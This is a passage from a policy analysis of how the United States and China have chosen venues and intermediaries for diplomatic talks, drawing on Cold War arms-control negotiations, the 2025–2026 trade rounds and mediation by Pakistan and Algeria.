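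Sullivan held the next six meetings in third countries, with Yang until 2022 and then with Wang. The meetings were small and long, and the two governments said little about them. The governments disclosed the Vienna and Malta meetings only when they were over or nearly over.

- Zurich, October 2021. The two sides agreed in principle that the presidents would meet by video, which they did in November.
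- Rome, March 2022. Russia had just invaded Ukraine. The presidents spoke by video four days later.
- Luxembourg, June 2022. The presidents spoke by phone in July and met in Bali in November.
- Vienna, May 2023. This meeting restarted high-level contact after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February. Blinken went to Beijing in June.
- Malta, September 2023. Sullivan and Wang talked for about twelve hours over two days. The presidents met near San Francisco in November.
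- Bangkok, January 2024. The agenda included the coming AI talks.

Each of these meetings came before a conversation between the presidents or a major visit, but the meetings may not have caused what followed, since advisers often meet because their leaders already intend to talk. Vienna is the strongest case for the method. Blinken had cancelled a trip to Beijing because of the balloon, and a visit to China that spring would have looked like forgiveness in Washington. Meeting in Austria let Sullivan and Wang talk for two days without either man hosting the other.

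By August 2024 relations were steady enough for Sullivan to go to Beijing, the first national security adviser to do so in eight years. There he met Xi Jinping and General Zhang Youxia, then the second most senior figure in the Chinese military command, neither of whom would have traveled to Malta to meet him. The presidents' nuclear statement in Lima followed less than three months later.

### The trade rounds, 2025–2026

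The trade consultation channel has followed a similar path, though the negotiators' travel plans had more influence on where it met. In May 2025 the United States had a 145% tariff on Chinese goods and China had a 125% tariff on American goods, and neither wanted to be the one to ask for talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already due to see the Swiss president, so Geneva was convenient. Several later rounds also took place where one delegation had other business.

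The South Korean round took place just as President Trump was leaving for Beijing. Caijing's *中美在韩国举行经贸磋商* (2026) carried a short Chinese state television report on the round, which described candid exchanges and mentioned no agreement. The New York talks lasted about eight hours and took place at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

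| Place | Date | Likely reason for the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 10–11 May 2025 | Bessent was visiting Switzerland | Each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days |
| London | 9–10 June 2025 | Vice Premier He Lifeng was visiting Britain | A framework for carrying out the Geneva deal, including rare earth exports |
| Stockholm | 28–29 July 2025 | Sweden had invited He | Groundwork for extending the truce by another 90 days |
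| Madrid | 14–15 September 2025 | Both sides had business in Spain | A framework deal on the ownership of TikTok |
| Kuala Lumpur | 25–26 October 2025 | Trump was attending a regional summit there | The outline of the deal the presidents made in Busan, South Korea, days later |
| Paris | March 2026 | Preparation for Trump's visit to Beijing | Groundwork for the Beijing summit |
| South Korea | 13 May 2026 | A stop on the way to Beijing | No agreement announced there |
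| New York | 20 September 2026 | Xi was due at the White House that Thursday | Common ground on tariff cuts and new trade bodies, and a first session on AI |

The two governments moved towards home soil as relations eased. The first five rounds all took place abroad, during a trade war and the truce that followed it. In 2026 the presidents exchanged visits, and the eighth round was in the United States. But that is one round out of eight, and the timing of the summits explains its location at least as well as trust does. Since October 2025 the negotiators have tended to meet shortly before their presidents do, at a place on the way to the summit. If the next summit were in Jakarta, the next round might well be in Singapore.

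Some talks take place by video. Bessent and He held a video call in July 2026, according to a Global Times headline. Video works for people who know each other and have a short agenda, but it is less suited to a first discussion of secret military systems.

The advisers and the trade negotiators between them met thirteen times in third countries, each time in a different city. If one city had offered something the others lacked, they would probably have returned to it. Both governments seem to have wanted a competent host and a convenient flight, which many countries can provide.

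### Does the home side get a better deal?

If negotiating at home brings an advantage, governments have a reason to insist on neutral ground even when relations are good. Brown and Baer (2011) found in three experiments, reported in *Location in negotiation*, that people bargain better in a space they feel is theirs. Washington University in St. Louis' *Playing hardball in negotiations* describes the experiments.

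In the first, the researchers gave some students a private office and 20 minutes to personalize it. These "residents" chose a chair and posters, put their name outside, wrote their schedule on a board and received a key. Each then bargained with another student over the price of a pound of coffee. "Visitors" believed that the resident had a lasting claim to the office, while a third group, the neutral parties, believed that the other student had only arrived a little earlier. Residents did best, followed by neutral parties and then visitors. The gap therefore seems to come from both an advantage to being at home and a disadvantage to being a guest.

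The second experiment repeated the design and added a questionnaire on confidence before the bargaining. Differences in confidence explained part of the gap. In the third, a fake assessment told visitors that they were skilled negotiators, and the boost to their confidence offset the home advantage.

According to Baer, the home side gets between 60% and 160% more value than the visitor. If two people were dividing $10, the one at home would get about $6.15 at the low end and $7.20 at the high end. *Will Having the Home-Field Advantage Help You Hit an Influence Home Run*, advice from the persuasion consultancy Influence at Work, concludes that a negotiator should insist on at least a neutral location.

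Those numbers are a poor guide to talks between governments. The students bargained alone over a single price, with no one to consult, whereas a trade delegation can refuse to sign until someone at home has read the text. Visitors in the experiment lost partly because they lacked confidence, which seems unlikely in a Chinese vice premier with control over rare earth exports. Negotiating in one's own country is also different from negotiating in one's own office. Bessent received He in a bank's headquarters, which belonged to neither of them.

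Brown and Baer studied distributive negotiation, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Talks about chip exports are partly distributive, but both governments benefit from a warning about a runaway AI system. Any home advantage should therefore be smaller in the parts of the AI dialogue that deal with incidents and testing.

The trade rounds are only a weak test of whether hosting gives an advantage. On neutral ground in Geneva, the two sides cut tariffs by the same number of points. The quick agreement on an incident channel after the New York round fits a home advantage, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the Americans had brought a proposal China could accept. That month's tariff diplomacy was no great success for the United States. In early November a $60 billion package of reciprocal cuts was still not final, according to The Korea Times' *US urged Beijing to implement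 commitments of Busan trade deal, Treasury says* (2026). Bessent was also still pressing China to honour its Busan promises. Promises made in a third country and plans made in the United States had both run into trouble in implementation.

The experiment may be a better guide to how delegates feel than to what they win. A guest who expects to be at a disadvantage may arrive more defensive, and Anchorage suggests that this can happen even to experienced diplomats.

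### Home soil, alternation or a third country

The strongest reason to meet in the United States or China is access to the host's decision-makers. Sullivan was able to meet Xi and a top general by going to Beijing. The host government can also bring in a local specialist when a technical question comes up.

If one country always hosts, however, the other is always the visitor. Alternating between the two countries avoids this, and the presidents have been doing so in 2026. Each government gets a turn to show its public that the other came to it. Officials also see more of the other country's laboratories and agencies than they would at talks in Geneva.

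When talks alternate between the two countries, one government has to invite the other and receive it politely each time, so a dispute about something else can stop the series. In 2023, Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the Chinese surveillance balloon. A dialogue that meets only around presidential visits has the same problem, and it will also lose its schedule when the visits stop.

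In a third country, neither side is visiting the other, so officials can meet even when a visit would be embarrassing. A technical group can also avoid the press that follows a summit. But both delegations work far from their ministries and depend on a host whose discretion they may doubt, as they did in Warsaw. Moving talks abroad can also look like a step backwards. If the two governments did this with the AI dialogue now, after a year of mutual visits, reporters would ask what had gone wrong.

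Alternating between the United States and China is the sensible starting point for the AI dialogue while relations are as good as they were in late 2026. The governments could agree in advance to move a session to a third country if a visit becomes impossible, so they would not have to negotiate the move during a quarrel. If the two sides had settled such details beforehand, the ambassadors' talks might have been open when the bombardment began in 1958. The incident channel should not depend on a venue.

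### Signs that a choice has failed

Some problems in talks are caused by the venue, but others would arise wherever the delegations met. Officials who blame the venue for a problem it didn't cause will waste months moving the talks to a new city.

The clearest sign of a bad venue is that negotiators stop saying what they came to say. In Anchorage the two sides addressed the cameras, and in Warsaw they passed notes. Changing rooms can help with both problems. Another sign is that the arrangements become the main dispute, as hospitality did in Anchorage. The 1958 argument over embassies could have done the same, but Dulles cared more about starting the talks than about where they were held.

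Postponements are harder to interpret. If one side keeps putting off a visit but still takes calls and sends experts to meetings elsewhere, the obstacle is probably the visit itself, and meeting in a third country may solve the problem. If it avoids all contact, as China did in Warsaw in 1970, it does not want to talk at that moment.

By 1957, the negotiators in Geneva were lower in rank, met less often and repeated their speeches. Such problems usually have nothing to do with the host city. Moving the talks to Warsaw restored them to ambassadorial rank, because both countries had ambassadors living there, but the two sides went on disagreeing about Taiwan for another eleven years.

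## How host cities were chosen for talks between nuclear rivals

When nuclear rivals met outside their own countries, both during the Cold War and more recently, convenience and habit often mattered more than strict neutrality in the choice of city. American and Soviet officials left detailed records of how they chose cities during the Cold War. Governments have released few files on more recent summits, so the reasons for those choices come mostly from public remarks and press reports.

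### Helsinki and Vienna, 1969–1972

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). On 11 June 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Washington could begin talks at the end of July. They had earlier discussed Geneva, but Rogers now thought other activities there made it less suitable and suggested Vienna or Helsinki, according to his report to the president in the State Department records. He also raised the idea of a couple of weeks of preliminary talks in Moscow or Washington.

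Nine days after Rogers made this offer, Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency and later the chief SALT negotiator, sent him a paper comparing possible sites. Smith wanted to reduce the "circus" around the talks. He ranked Washington and Moscow first, then Vienna, Geneva, and Helsinki.

The Soviets chose Helsinki, which Smith described in his memoirs as "almost at Leningrad's back door". He complained that the city was unfit for winter negotiations and got security officials to warn about Soviet agents in Finland. Rogers felt that the United States had offered the Soviets a choice and that their decision amounted to a contract.

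Finland wanted to host the talks, and its ambassador to the United Nations, Max Jakobson, had prepared a proposal to host both SALT and a European security conference, according to Halmesvirta (2025). In September, three months after Smith had ranked Helsinki last, Rogers told the Finnish foreign minister that Washington was thinking of proposing it as one possible site. The minister replied that Finland would be pleased if both powers wanted Helsinki, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Finland*.

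President Nixon learned of the result in October, when Dobrynin handed him a draft announcement that named Helsinki and 17 November. Nixon asked why the talks would not be in Vienna, and said Rogers had been instructed to point out the difficulties with Helsinki. Dobrynin joked that Rogers had told the Soviet foreign minister only "to hell with 'Sinki". According to the State Department memorandum of the conversation, Dobrynin then suggested, as a compromise, that the talks begin in Helsinki and move to Vienna.

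The two sides soon remembered this differently. By December the Soviet negotiator was telling Smith that the talks had to stay in Helsinki. Nixon told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to remind Dobrynin that "we gave in on Helsinki and why not Vienna". The Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* shows that Kissinger asked the ambassador for Vienna while conceding that Moscow had "problems" with it. Nixon would also have accepted Geneva.

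The preliminary meetings in Helsinki ended on 22 December, and the main talks opened in Vienna on 16 April 1970, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Bilateral Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)* (1975). The delegations then alternated between the two cities, staying several months at a time, so each government got its preferred city for half the sessions. Edward Rowny, an American general who worked on the later negotiations, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that rotation became a "logistic headache", which he said was why the two sides settled on Geneva for the next rounds.

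SALT succeeded in May 1972, when the two leaders signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing some offensive weapons for five years. But they signed in Moscow, and the main bargain came out of a back channel in Washington, according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*. At the Soviet embassy on 9 January 1971, Kissinger told Dobrynin that the United States would accept a deal on missile defences if the Soviets stopped building new long-range missiles while talks on offensive weapons continued. Moscow accepted the outline in late April.

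Smith's delegation had resumed work in Vienna on 15 March without knowing that this channel existed. At one point the Soviets formally proposed in Vienna something Kissinger had already rejected in Washington. The delegations in Helsinki and Vienna did the detailed drafting, which no back channel could have done, but the governments broke the deadlock elsewhere.

### Geneva and the missile talks of the 1980s

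By 1981 Geneva was the usual place for American–Soviet arms talks. When Secretary of State Alexander Haig and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko met in New York that September, they agreed to open talks on medium-range missiles in Geneva on 30 November. They argued about whether their announcement could mention Geneva, but the State Department record shows no argument about the choice of city.

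Officials had held preliminary talks on these missiles in Geneva in the autumn of 1980, under President Carter. Haig did not want the Reagan administration to inherit any commitments from those talks, so he proposed leaving Geneva out of the announcement. Gromyko answered that an announcement with neither a time nor a place would sound like a riddle, and that his colleagues would ask whether the two sides were to discuss the origins of the universe. The two men tried several vaguer phrases before Haig went back to "discussed earlier in Geneva".

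Holding talks in a familiar city can therefore draw attention to old commitments. A proposal to return the AI dialogue to Geneva could raise the same difficulty, because the Trump administration would seem to be resuming the Biden administration's talks.

In Geneva, the delegations alternated between the American and Soviet missions, at opposite ends of the Avenue de la Paix, according to The Press' *Arms talks adjourn* (1981). Each side could therefore host talks in a neutral city while using its own staff and secure rooms. Chinese and American ambassadors in Warsaw had taken more than eleven years to accept a similar arrangement.

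None of this helped resolve the substantive dispute. Moscow wanted to stop the deployment of American Pershing II missiles in Europe without giving up its own SS-20s, while Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. In the summer of 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the mountains outside Geneva, but both governments rejected it. The United States deployed the Pershings in November 1983 and the Soviets walked out, according to *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016), from ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' recollections. The Soviets broke off the parallel talks on long-range weapons soon afterwards.

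In January 1985 Gromyko and the new American secretary of state, George Shultz, met in Geneva for more than 14 hours and agreed to resume arms talks. The Soviets dropped their vow not to return until American missiles left Europe, and the Americans dropped their refusal to negotiate over research on missile defences in space. The communiqué left diplomats to settle the site and opening date within a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Full-Scale Arms Talks to Resume* (1985). The ministers evidently did not think the site important enough to delay the announcement.

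The talks opened in Geneva that March. In December 1987, Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Washington to sign a treaty abolishing these missiles. The START treaty on long-range weapons followed in 1991. The United States and Russia negotiated its successor, New START, in 2009 and 2010, again mainly in Geneva. Both delegations had long used offices there, and neither side seems to have seriously contested the choice of city. The two presidents signed New START in Prague.

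### Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986

When choosing a city, leaders also consider that a visit can look like a favour to the host. In May 1985, after a meeting in Vienna, Gromyko took Shultz aside and suggested a first summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, in Moscow. Shultz said it was the Soviets' turn to come to Washington, since recent summits had been in Moscow, Vladivostok, Helsinki and Vienna. Gromyko said Washington was out of the question and wanted a third country in Europe.

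When Shultz asked Gromyko whether he meant Geneva, Gromyko replied, "If you say Geneva, I'll have to say Helsinki," according to the memoir passage that accompanies the Office of the Historian's *Talking Points for Secretary of State Shultz*. Gromyko may simply have felt unable to accept the first city an American proposed. The leaders still met in Geneva in November. They declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and agreed to visit each other's countries over the next two years.

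Those visits were slow to come. Blanton and Savranskaya recount in *Reykjavik* that relations were poor through most of 1986, and that Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that September to propose a quick working meeting, "maybe just for one day", in Iceland or London. Iceland was practical because it lay between the two capitals, and a short meeting there needed none of the ceremony of a state visit. Reagan's flight took a little over five hours, based on the times in the State Department record.

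Iceland belonged to NATO, and Reagan landed at Keflavik, where the American military had a base. Gorbachev himself had proposed meeting there, so Moscow plainly did not think an alliance with its rival disqualified a host.

The Americans worried more about who had asked for the meeting. On 30 September Steve Sestanovich of the White House staff warned that Gorbachev's proposal could make him appear to be in control, and that the early date might suggest the Soviets could extract concessions in return for a summit. Sestanovich (1986), in *The Iceland Pre-Summit*, wanted the president to strengthen his position before leaving. An invitation from Iceland might have avoided this problem, but Iceland provided only the house.

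At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October, the two leaders came close to a sweeping agreement but failed over limits on testing missile defences. The talks seemed to have collapsed at the time, but they looked more successful later because some of what the leaders had settled on medium-range missiles went into the 1987 treaty.

### Singapore, Helsinki and Hanoi, 2018–2019

Donald Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, first met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. Trump had publicly suggested meeting in a building on the border between the two Koreas, and reports also mentioned Geneva and the Mongolian capital, Ulaanbaatar. Singapore had embassies from both the United States and North Korea, and its police could close off an island resort for a day.

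Singapore's drawback was its distance from Pyongyang, nearly 5,000 kilometres. There were doubts about whether Kim's ageing Soviet-built aircraft could make the trip safely, which seemed to limit the choice of host cities. China, a third party, removed that limit within weeks by lending him a Boeing 747.

Trump and Kim signed a short statement in which North Korea promised to work towards complete denuclearisation. The statement included no timetable and no way to verify compliance. North Korea returned some remains of American soldiers that summer but kept its nuclear weapons.

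A month later Trump met Vladimir Putin in Helsinki, where they signed nothing. Trump was already in Europe for a NATO summit and a visit to Britain, and Finland borders Russia. SBS's *Why Trump-Putin summit is in Helsinki* pointed to Finland's record of neutrality and its position outside NATO, and noted that American and Russian military chiefs had met there in 2008 after Russia's war with Georgia. World Politics Review's *Why Finland’s Hosting of the Trump-Putin Summit* placed Helsinki with Vienna and Geneva in a "small club" of cities linked to great-power bargaining. Hosting one summit makes a city an obvious candidate for the next.

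Trump and Kim chose Vietnam for their second summit, in February 2019. The Americans reportedly preferred Da Nang, a coastal city that had recently hosted a large regional summit. North Korea wanted Hanoi, where it has an embassy, and the two sides met there. Kim could also reach Vietnam by train through China, a journey of more than two days. American officials liked the symbolism of a former enemy that had grown richer after making peace with the United States.

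The talks broke down on the second day. Kim wanted relief from the main international sanctions in return for closing the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and Trump thought he was asking too much. The leaders left without holding the scheduled lunch and signing ceremony.

Hanoi was no worse a host than Singapore, but Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un had more to agree on when they met there in 2019. They had signed only a statement of aims in Singapore the year before. In Hanoi they had to decide which sanctions the United States would lift in return for which nuclear facilities North Korea would dismantle. Their officials had not settled this beforehand, and the two leaders could not settle it in two days.

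### Geneva in 2021 and Switzerland's loss of favour

In April 2021 Joe Biden proposed a summit with Putin in a third country. Austria and Finland offered to host it. Biden was due in Britain and Brussels that June, so most of Europe would have been convenient. The two presidents met in Geneva, which was easy for both to reach, had experience with large security operations and had hosted the Reagan–Gorbachev summit. Helsinki would have reminded American voters of Trump's meeting with Putin there, which may have counted against it.

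The summit went roughly as planned. The presidents repeated the 1985 statement on nuclear war and agreed to send their ambassadors back to their posts and set up a dialogue on nuclear stability. Bugos reported for the Arms Control Association that the commission that oversees New START also met in Geneva that October, for the first time since the pandemic began. The stability dialogue stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

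Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia four days after the invasion of Ukraine. By April it had frozen Russian assets worth 7.5 billion Swiss francs, according to bne IntelliNews' *New START missile treaty suspended as tensions escalate between Russia and US*. Russia stopped regarding Switzerland as a neutral location for nuclear talks, Bloomberg (2022) reported. In August 2022 Russia also refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow.

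The Swiss government said that it was still neutral, and under the older legal definition it had a good case. The law of neutrality forbids a neutral state to take part in a war or give military support to one side, but it allows economic sanctions. Switzerland also refused to let other countries pass Swiss-made ammunition on to Ukraine. But a host needs both rivals to accept it, and Russia did not have to accept the Swiss definition.

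Russia applied its standard unevenly. Finland had applied the European Union's earlier sanctions on Russia since 2014, yet Putin went to Helsinki in 2018. In mid-November 2022, Bloomberg reported, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, Sergei Naryshkin, met the CIA director in Ankara. Turkey belongs to NATO but had not joined the sanctions. Russia seems to have cared more about what a government had recently done to it than about that government's formal alliances. The break with Switzerland was probably sharper because of the scale of the 2022 sanctions and because the Swiss had held back from most such measures in 2014.

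### The meeting in Cairo that never took place

In 2022, the United States and Russia agreed that the New START treaty's commission would meet in Cairo to address a dispute over inspections. Geneva was unacceptable to Moscow, while Egypt had good relations with both countries and had not joined the sanctions on Russia. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed inspectors to visit the other's bases. The two countries had paused those visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia blocked their return in August 2022.

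On 17 November Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, announced that the commission would meet there from 29 November to 6 December (TASS, *Diplomat announces dates of new Russia-US meeting on START Treaty*). Russia called the meeting off on 28 November, the day before it was due to open. American officials said it had done so "abruptly and without explanation", in the words of Lee (2022), *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks*.

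Russian officials explained the decision the next day. Ryabkov said that Washington wanted to discuss only the return of inspectors, while Moscow had other priorities, according to The New Arab's *Russia says it had 'no choice' but to cancel 'New START'* (2022). He also complained that the United States was not fully carrying out the treaty and cited the war in Ukraine, according to Bugos's *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (2022). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia had made the decision "on the political level" because of the state of relations with Washington, according to TASS's *Russia expects US to attempt to organize New START commission's session*.

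None of these reasons concerned Egypt. Moving the meeting had dealt with Russia's objection to Switzerland, but Russia stayed away anyway because of the agenda and the war, and it would probably have stayed away from Geneva too. Its objection to Geneva may have been sincere, but it was not the main obstacle.

Ryabkov insisted this was "not a cancellation, but a postponement". A week later he said the wider talks on nuclear stability were also on pause, according to TASS's *Russian-US talks on strategic stability put on pause* (2022). American officials kept offering to reschedule. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and the commission did not reconvene.

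The delay did harm, although the venue did not cause the failure. The commission had last met in October 2021, and inspectors had been absent for well over two years by the time the governments had a new place and date. If the two sides had already agreed on a backup city, American officials might have learned Russia's discouraging answer some months earlier.

Russia ruled out Geneva as a venue after Switzerland imposed sanctions on it, but American and Chinese officials still met there to discuss AI in 2024 and trade in 2025. For the United States and China, the nearest equivalent to the Swiss sanctions would be a host taking sides over technology. The Netherlands, for instance, restricts sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, so Beijing could reasonably question its neutrality as a host for AI talks.

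### Riyadh and Anchorage, 2025

In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. The court's more than 120 member countries, including Switzerland, Austria, Finland and Iceland, must carry out its warrants. This made it legally difficult to host him in Geneva, Vienna, Helsinki or Reykjavik, whatever their governments thought about sanctions. A legal obligation is easier to check than a reputation for neutrality, so planners should check for one first. American and Chinese leaders face no such warrant.

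When the Trump administration reopened talks with Russia in February 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov met in Riyadh. Russia had also considered the United Arab Emirates as a venue. Neither Gulf state belonged to the International Criminal Court or had joined the Western sanctions on Russia. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was on good terms with both presidents and had earned some trust as an intermediary, having just helped secure the release of an American held in Russia.

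The ministers agreed to start restoring their embassies' work and to name negotiators on the war in Ukraine. In late March, American teams held separate talks with Russia and Ukraine in Riyadh. The talks produced statements about safe shipping in the Black Sea, but Russia attached conditions about sanctions, and the arrangement did not take full effect. The Saudis had provided equally good facilities for both rounds.

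For the presidents' own meeting that August, Putin publicly suggested the United Arab Emirates. A day later Trump announced Alaska. The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court, and Russian officials pointed out that Russia and the United States are neighbours across the Bering Strait. The organisers chose a military base in Anchorage, which was easy to secure in the middle of the tourist season.

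Trump hosted Putin on American soil, in Anchorage. Critics said the red-carpet welcome rewarded Putin before he had conceded anything. The presidents talked for about three hours and left without a ceasefire in Ukraine. American and Chinese officials had quarrelled in the same city in 2021, but the choice of city is not a plausible cause of both disappointing outcomes.

### Do some cities produce agreements?

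The table compares these cases on the three measures of success: meeting, agreement and durability.

| City and date | Took place | Agreement | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki and Vienna, 1969–72 | Yes | Missile defence treaty and a freeze on some offensive weapons | Yes; the United States left the treaty in 2002 |
| Geneva, 1981–83 | Yes, until the Soviet walkout | None | – |
| Geneva, November 1985 | Yes | Statement on nuclear war; plan for mutual visits | Yes, though the visits came late |
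| Geneva, 1985–91 | Yes | Treaties on medium-range and long-range missiles | The first until 2019, the second until it expired in 2009 |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | Yes | None at the time | – |
| Geneva, 2009–10 | Yes | New START | Largely, until Russia blocked inspections in 2022 |
| Singapore, 2018 | Yes | Short statement of aims | Very little of it |
| Helsinki, 2018 | Yes | None | – |
| Hanoi, 2019 | Yes | None | – |
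| Geneva, 2021 | Yes | Return of ambassadors; stability dialogue | The dialogue lasted about seven months |
| Cairo, 2022 | No | – | – |
| Riyadh, February 2025 | Yes | Work on embassies; naming of negotiators | In part |
| Anchorage, 2025 | Yes | None | – |

Geneva has the better record by a simple count. Four of its five entries led to an agreement, compared with three of the eight elsewhere.

Geneva's record mostly reflects which talks were held there. The United States and the Soviet Union sent their long technical negotiations to Geneva after their leaders had decided that a treaty was worth pursuing, and they gave the delegations years to finish. The Hanoi summit lasted two days and the Anchorage summit an afternoon. Helsinki and Vienna did as well as Geneva when they hosted the same kind of negotiation.

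Geneva's two summits also did better than most of the others, and the length of the talks cannot explain that. But they produced modest agreements that required neither side to give up a weapon, and two summits are too few to support any conclusion about a city. The results also depend on how outcomes are counted. The gap narrows if Reykjavik is partly credited for the 1987 treaty, and counting the medium-range and long-range talks separately would give Geneva one more success and one more failure.

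Comparing talks held in the same city is a better test of whether the venue matters. In 1983 the Soviets walked out of missile talks in Geneva. Four years later, negotiators there completed a treaty on the same class of weapons, so the city cannot explain the difference. By then Gorbachev had come to power and dropped his insistence that any deal on these missiles depend on limits to American missile defences. The United States had also deployed its own missiles in Europe, so Moscow stood to gain from abolishing them.

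Keeping talks in one suitable city plausibly helps a negotiation that lasts years, because the delegations can resume with offices, interpreters and files in place. Rowny's complaint about rotation and the speed with which the talks resumed in 1985 both support this. Defenders of a traditional venue could argue that Geneva made the later success easier in this way, but Vienna or Helsinki could have served equally well.

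Crediting a city because leaders signed a treaty there is also misleading. The treaties in the table were negotiated in Geneva, Helsinki and Vienna and through a back channel in Washington, while the presidents signed them in Moscow, Washington and Prague. Governments usually choose the signing city for ceremonial reasons, after the difficult work is over.

The first column also calls for some caution because it may understate how often venues stop talks between nuclear rivals. Twelve of the thirteen talks took place, and Egypt, the planned host of the other, was not the reason it did not. But the table includes only talks for which the governments had agreed on a city, so it omits any that failed earlier because the two sides could not agree on one.

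These cases give American and Chinese officials little reason to look for a city with a record of breakthroughs. If both sides accept several places, they can choose the one that lets the right specialists attend and keep working. For a single meeting between leaders, the nearest secure place on both itineraries will usually do.

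## When a third party carries messages or mediates

Governments that are willing to meet need only a venue. Rivals need a go-between when neither can approach the other without risking a public rebuff, and a mediator when they can talk but do not believe each other. The third parties they have accepted were seldom strictly neutral. Most had access to decision-makers on both sides, and most had their own reasons for wanting the contact to succeed.

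### Pakistan and Romania, 1969–1971

President Nixon's administration sent China private signals through Paris and Warsaw and through the leaders of Romania and Pakistan, according to Dube, who annotated the declassified documents. On a world tour in the summer of 1969, Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, and Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, to tell Beijing he wanted better relations. Pakistan was close to China because both were rivals of India. Communist Romania had stayed on good terms with Beijing after China and the Soviet Union fell out.

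The Americans did not know which messenger the Chinese would answer, so it made sense to try two. They could also check one messenger's account of a reply against the other's. The drawback was that more people knew about the contacts.

Nixon repeated the request to both leaders in Washington in October 1970, and Yahya took it to Beijing the next month. In December Pakistan's ambassador brought Kissinger a reply from Premier Zhou Enlai, which said that an American envoy would be welcome to discuss Taiwan. Zhou noted that the proposal had come "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head". The Romanian ambassador delivered a similar reply in January 1971, which added that Nixon himself would be welcome. The White House replied through Pakistan with an unsigned note on plain paper, which it could disown if the note leaked.

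Pakistan then became the main messenger, probably because the Chinese trusted it more than they trusted Romania. Romania belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, so anything its officials knew might reach Moscow, and fear of Moscow was a large part of why Washington and Beijing were drawing closer.

Even a trusted messenger could not make either side answer. The United States and China exchanged few messages in early 1971, while South Vietnamese troops fought in Laos with American air support. The exchange picked up in April, after China invited an American table tennis team. Burr (2002) edited a declassified record of the decisive months, from September 1970 to July 1971.

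Pakistan's last service was to help Kissinger travel to China in secret. The US State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972* records that he met the American ambassador to Pakistan, Joseph Farland, in California on 7 May to plan the trip. During an official visit to Islamabad that July, Kissinger pretended to fall ill at dinner, and Yahya insisted that he recover at a hill station several hours' drive away. According to The China Project's *Kissinger’s secret trip in 1971 that paved the way for U.S.-China relations* (2020), the government limousine that went there was a decoy, and neither the press nor the American embassy staff at the dinner knew it. Kissinger flew to Beijing instead and came back with an agreement that Nixon would visit.

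In return, Pakistan gained Nixon's goodwill when it badly needed it. In the spring of 1971 its army was massacring civilians in East Pakistan, but Nixon's administration stayed silent, and he told his officials not to "squeeze Yahya". This was partly out of gratitude, but Dawn, reporting on declassified papers, says that the administration already preferred Pakistan to India, which it considered the stronger of the two because of Soviet military aid. Pakistan still lost the war that December, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. The episode suggests a risk in using a go-between, since a government that depends on one will find it hard to criticise it, even for serious abuses.

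Within weeks of Kissinger's trip, the two governments were exchanging messages directly in Paris. They had needed a go-between for about two years, until each was confident the other would answer.

### Algeria, 1980–1981

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days. Its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, forbade direct negotiations. Early in 1980, a French lawyer and an Argentine businessman worked out a release plan with Iran's foreign minister, but it collapsed because Khomeini did not support it and the minister could not free the hostages on his own.

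In November 1980 Iran's parliament set four conditions for releasing the American hostages, and Iran chose Algeria as the intermediary. Algeria was a Muslim country that had also had a revolution, and it already represented Iranian interests in Washington. Warren Christopher, the American deputy secretary of state, flew to Algiers to begin exchanging messages through the Algerians.

Algeria started as a go-between, but its team soon began questioning each side about its proposals and explaining to the Iranians why an American president could not simply hand over the late Shah's fortune, as Iran demanded. The team included the foreign minister, the ambassadors to Washington and Tehran, and the governor of the central bank.

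The hardest problem was the order of the exchange. Iran would not free the hostages until it saw its frozen money, and the United States would not release the money until the hostages were out. The deal moved nearly $8 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that all 52 hostages had left Iran safely, the money could be paid out. Algeria also issued the agreement as its own declarations, which the two governments accepted separately, so neither had to sign a treaty with the other.

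The hostages left Iran on 20 January 1981. Algeria gained prestige but little else, and the United States went on arming Morocco, Algeria's main rival. American–Iranian relations did not recover, and Algeria had no mandate to repair them.

The timing would have helped any intermediary. The Shah had died, Iraq had invaded Iran, and the Iranians had reason to reach a deal before Ronald Reagan took office. But using an Algerian account as escrow did help, because it meant neither side had to risk acting first.

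### Oman, 2012–2013

Oman earned its role as an intermediary by first helping to free three American hikers whom Iran had imprisoned. Their release, between 2010 and 2011, showed Washington that the Omanis could reach people with authority in Tehran. Sultan Qaboos then offered to arrange secret talks about Iran's nuclear programme.

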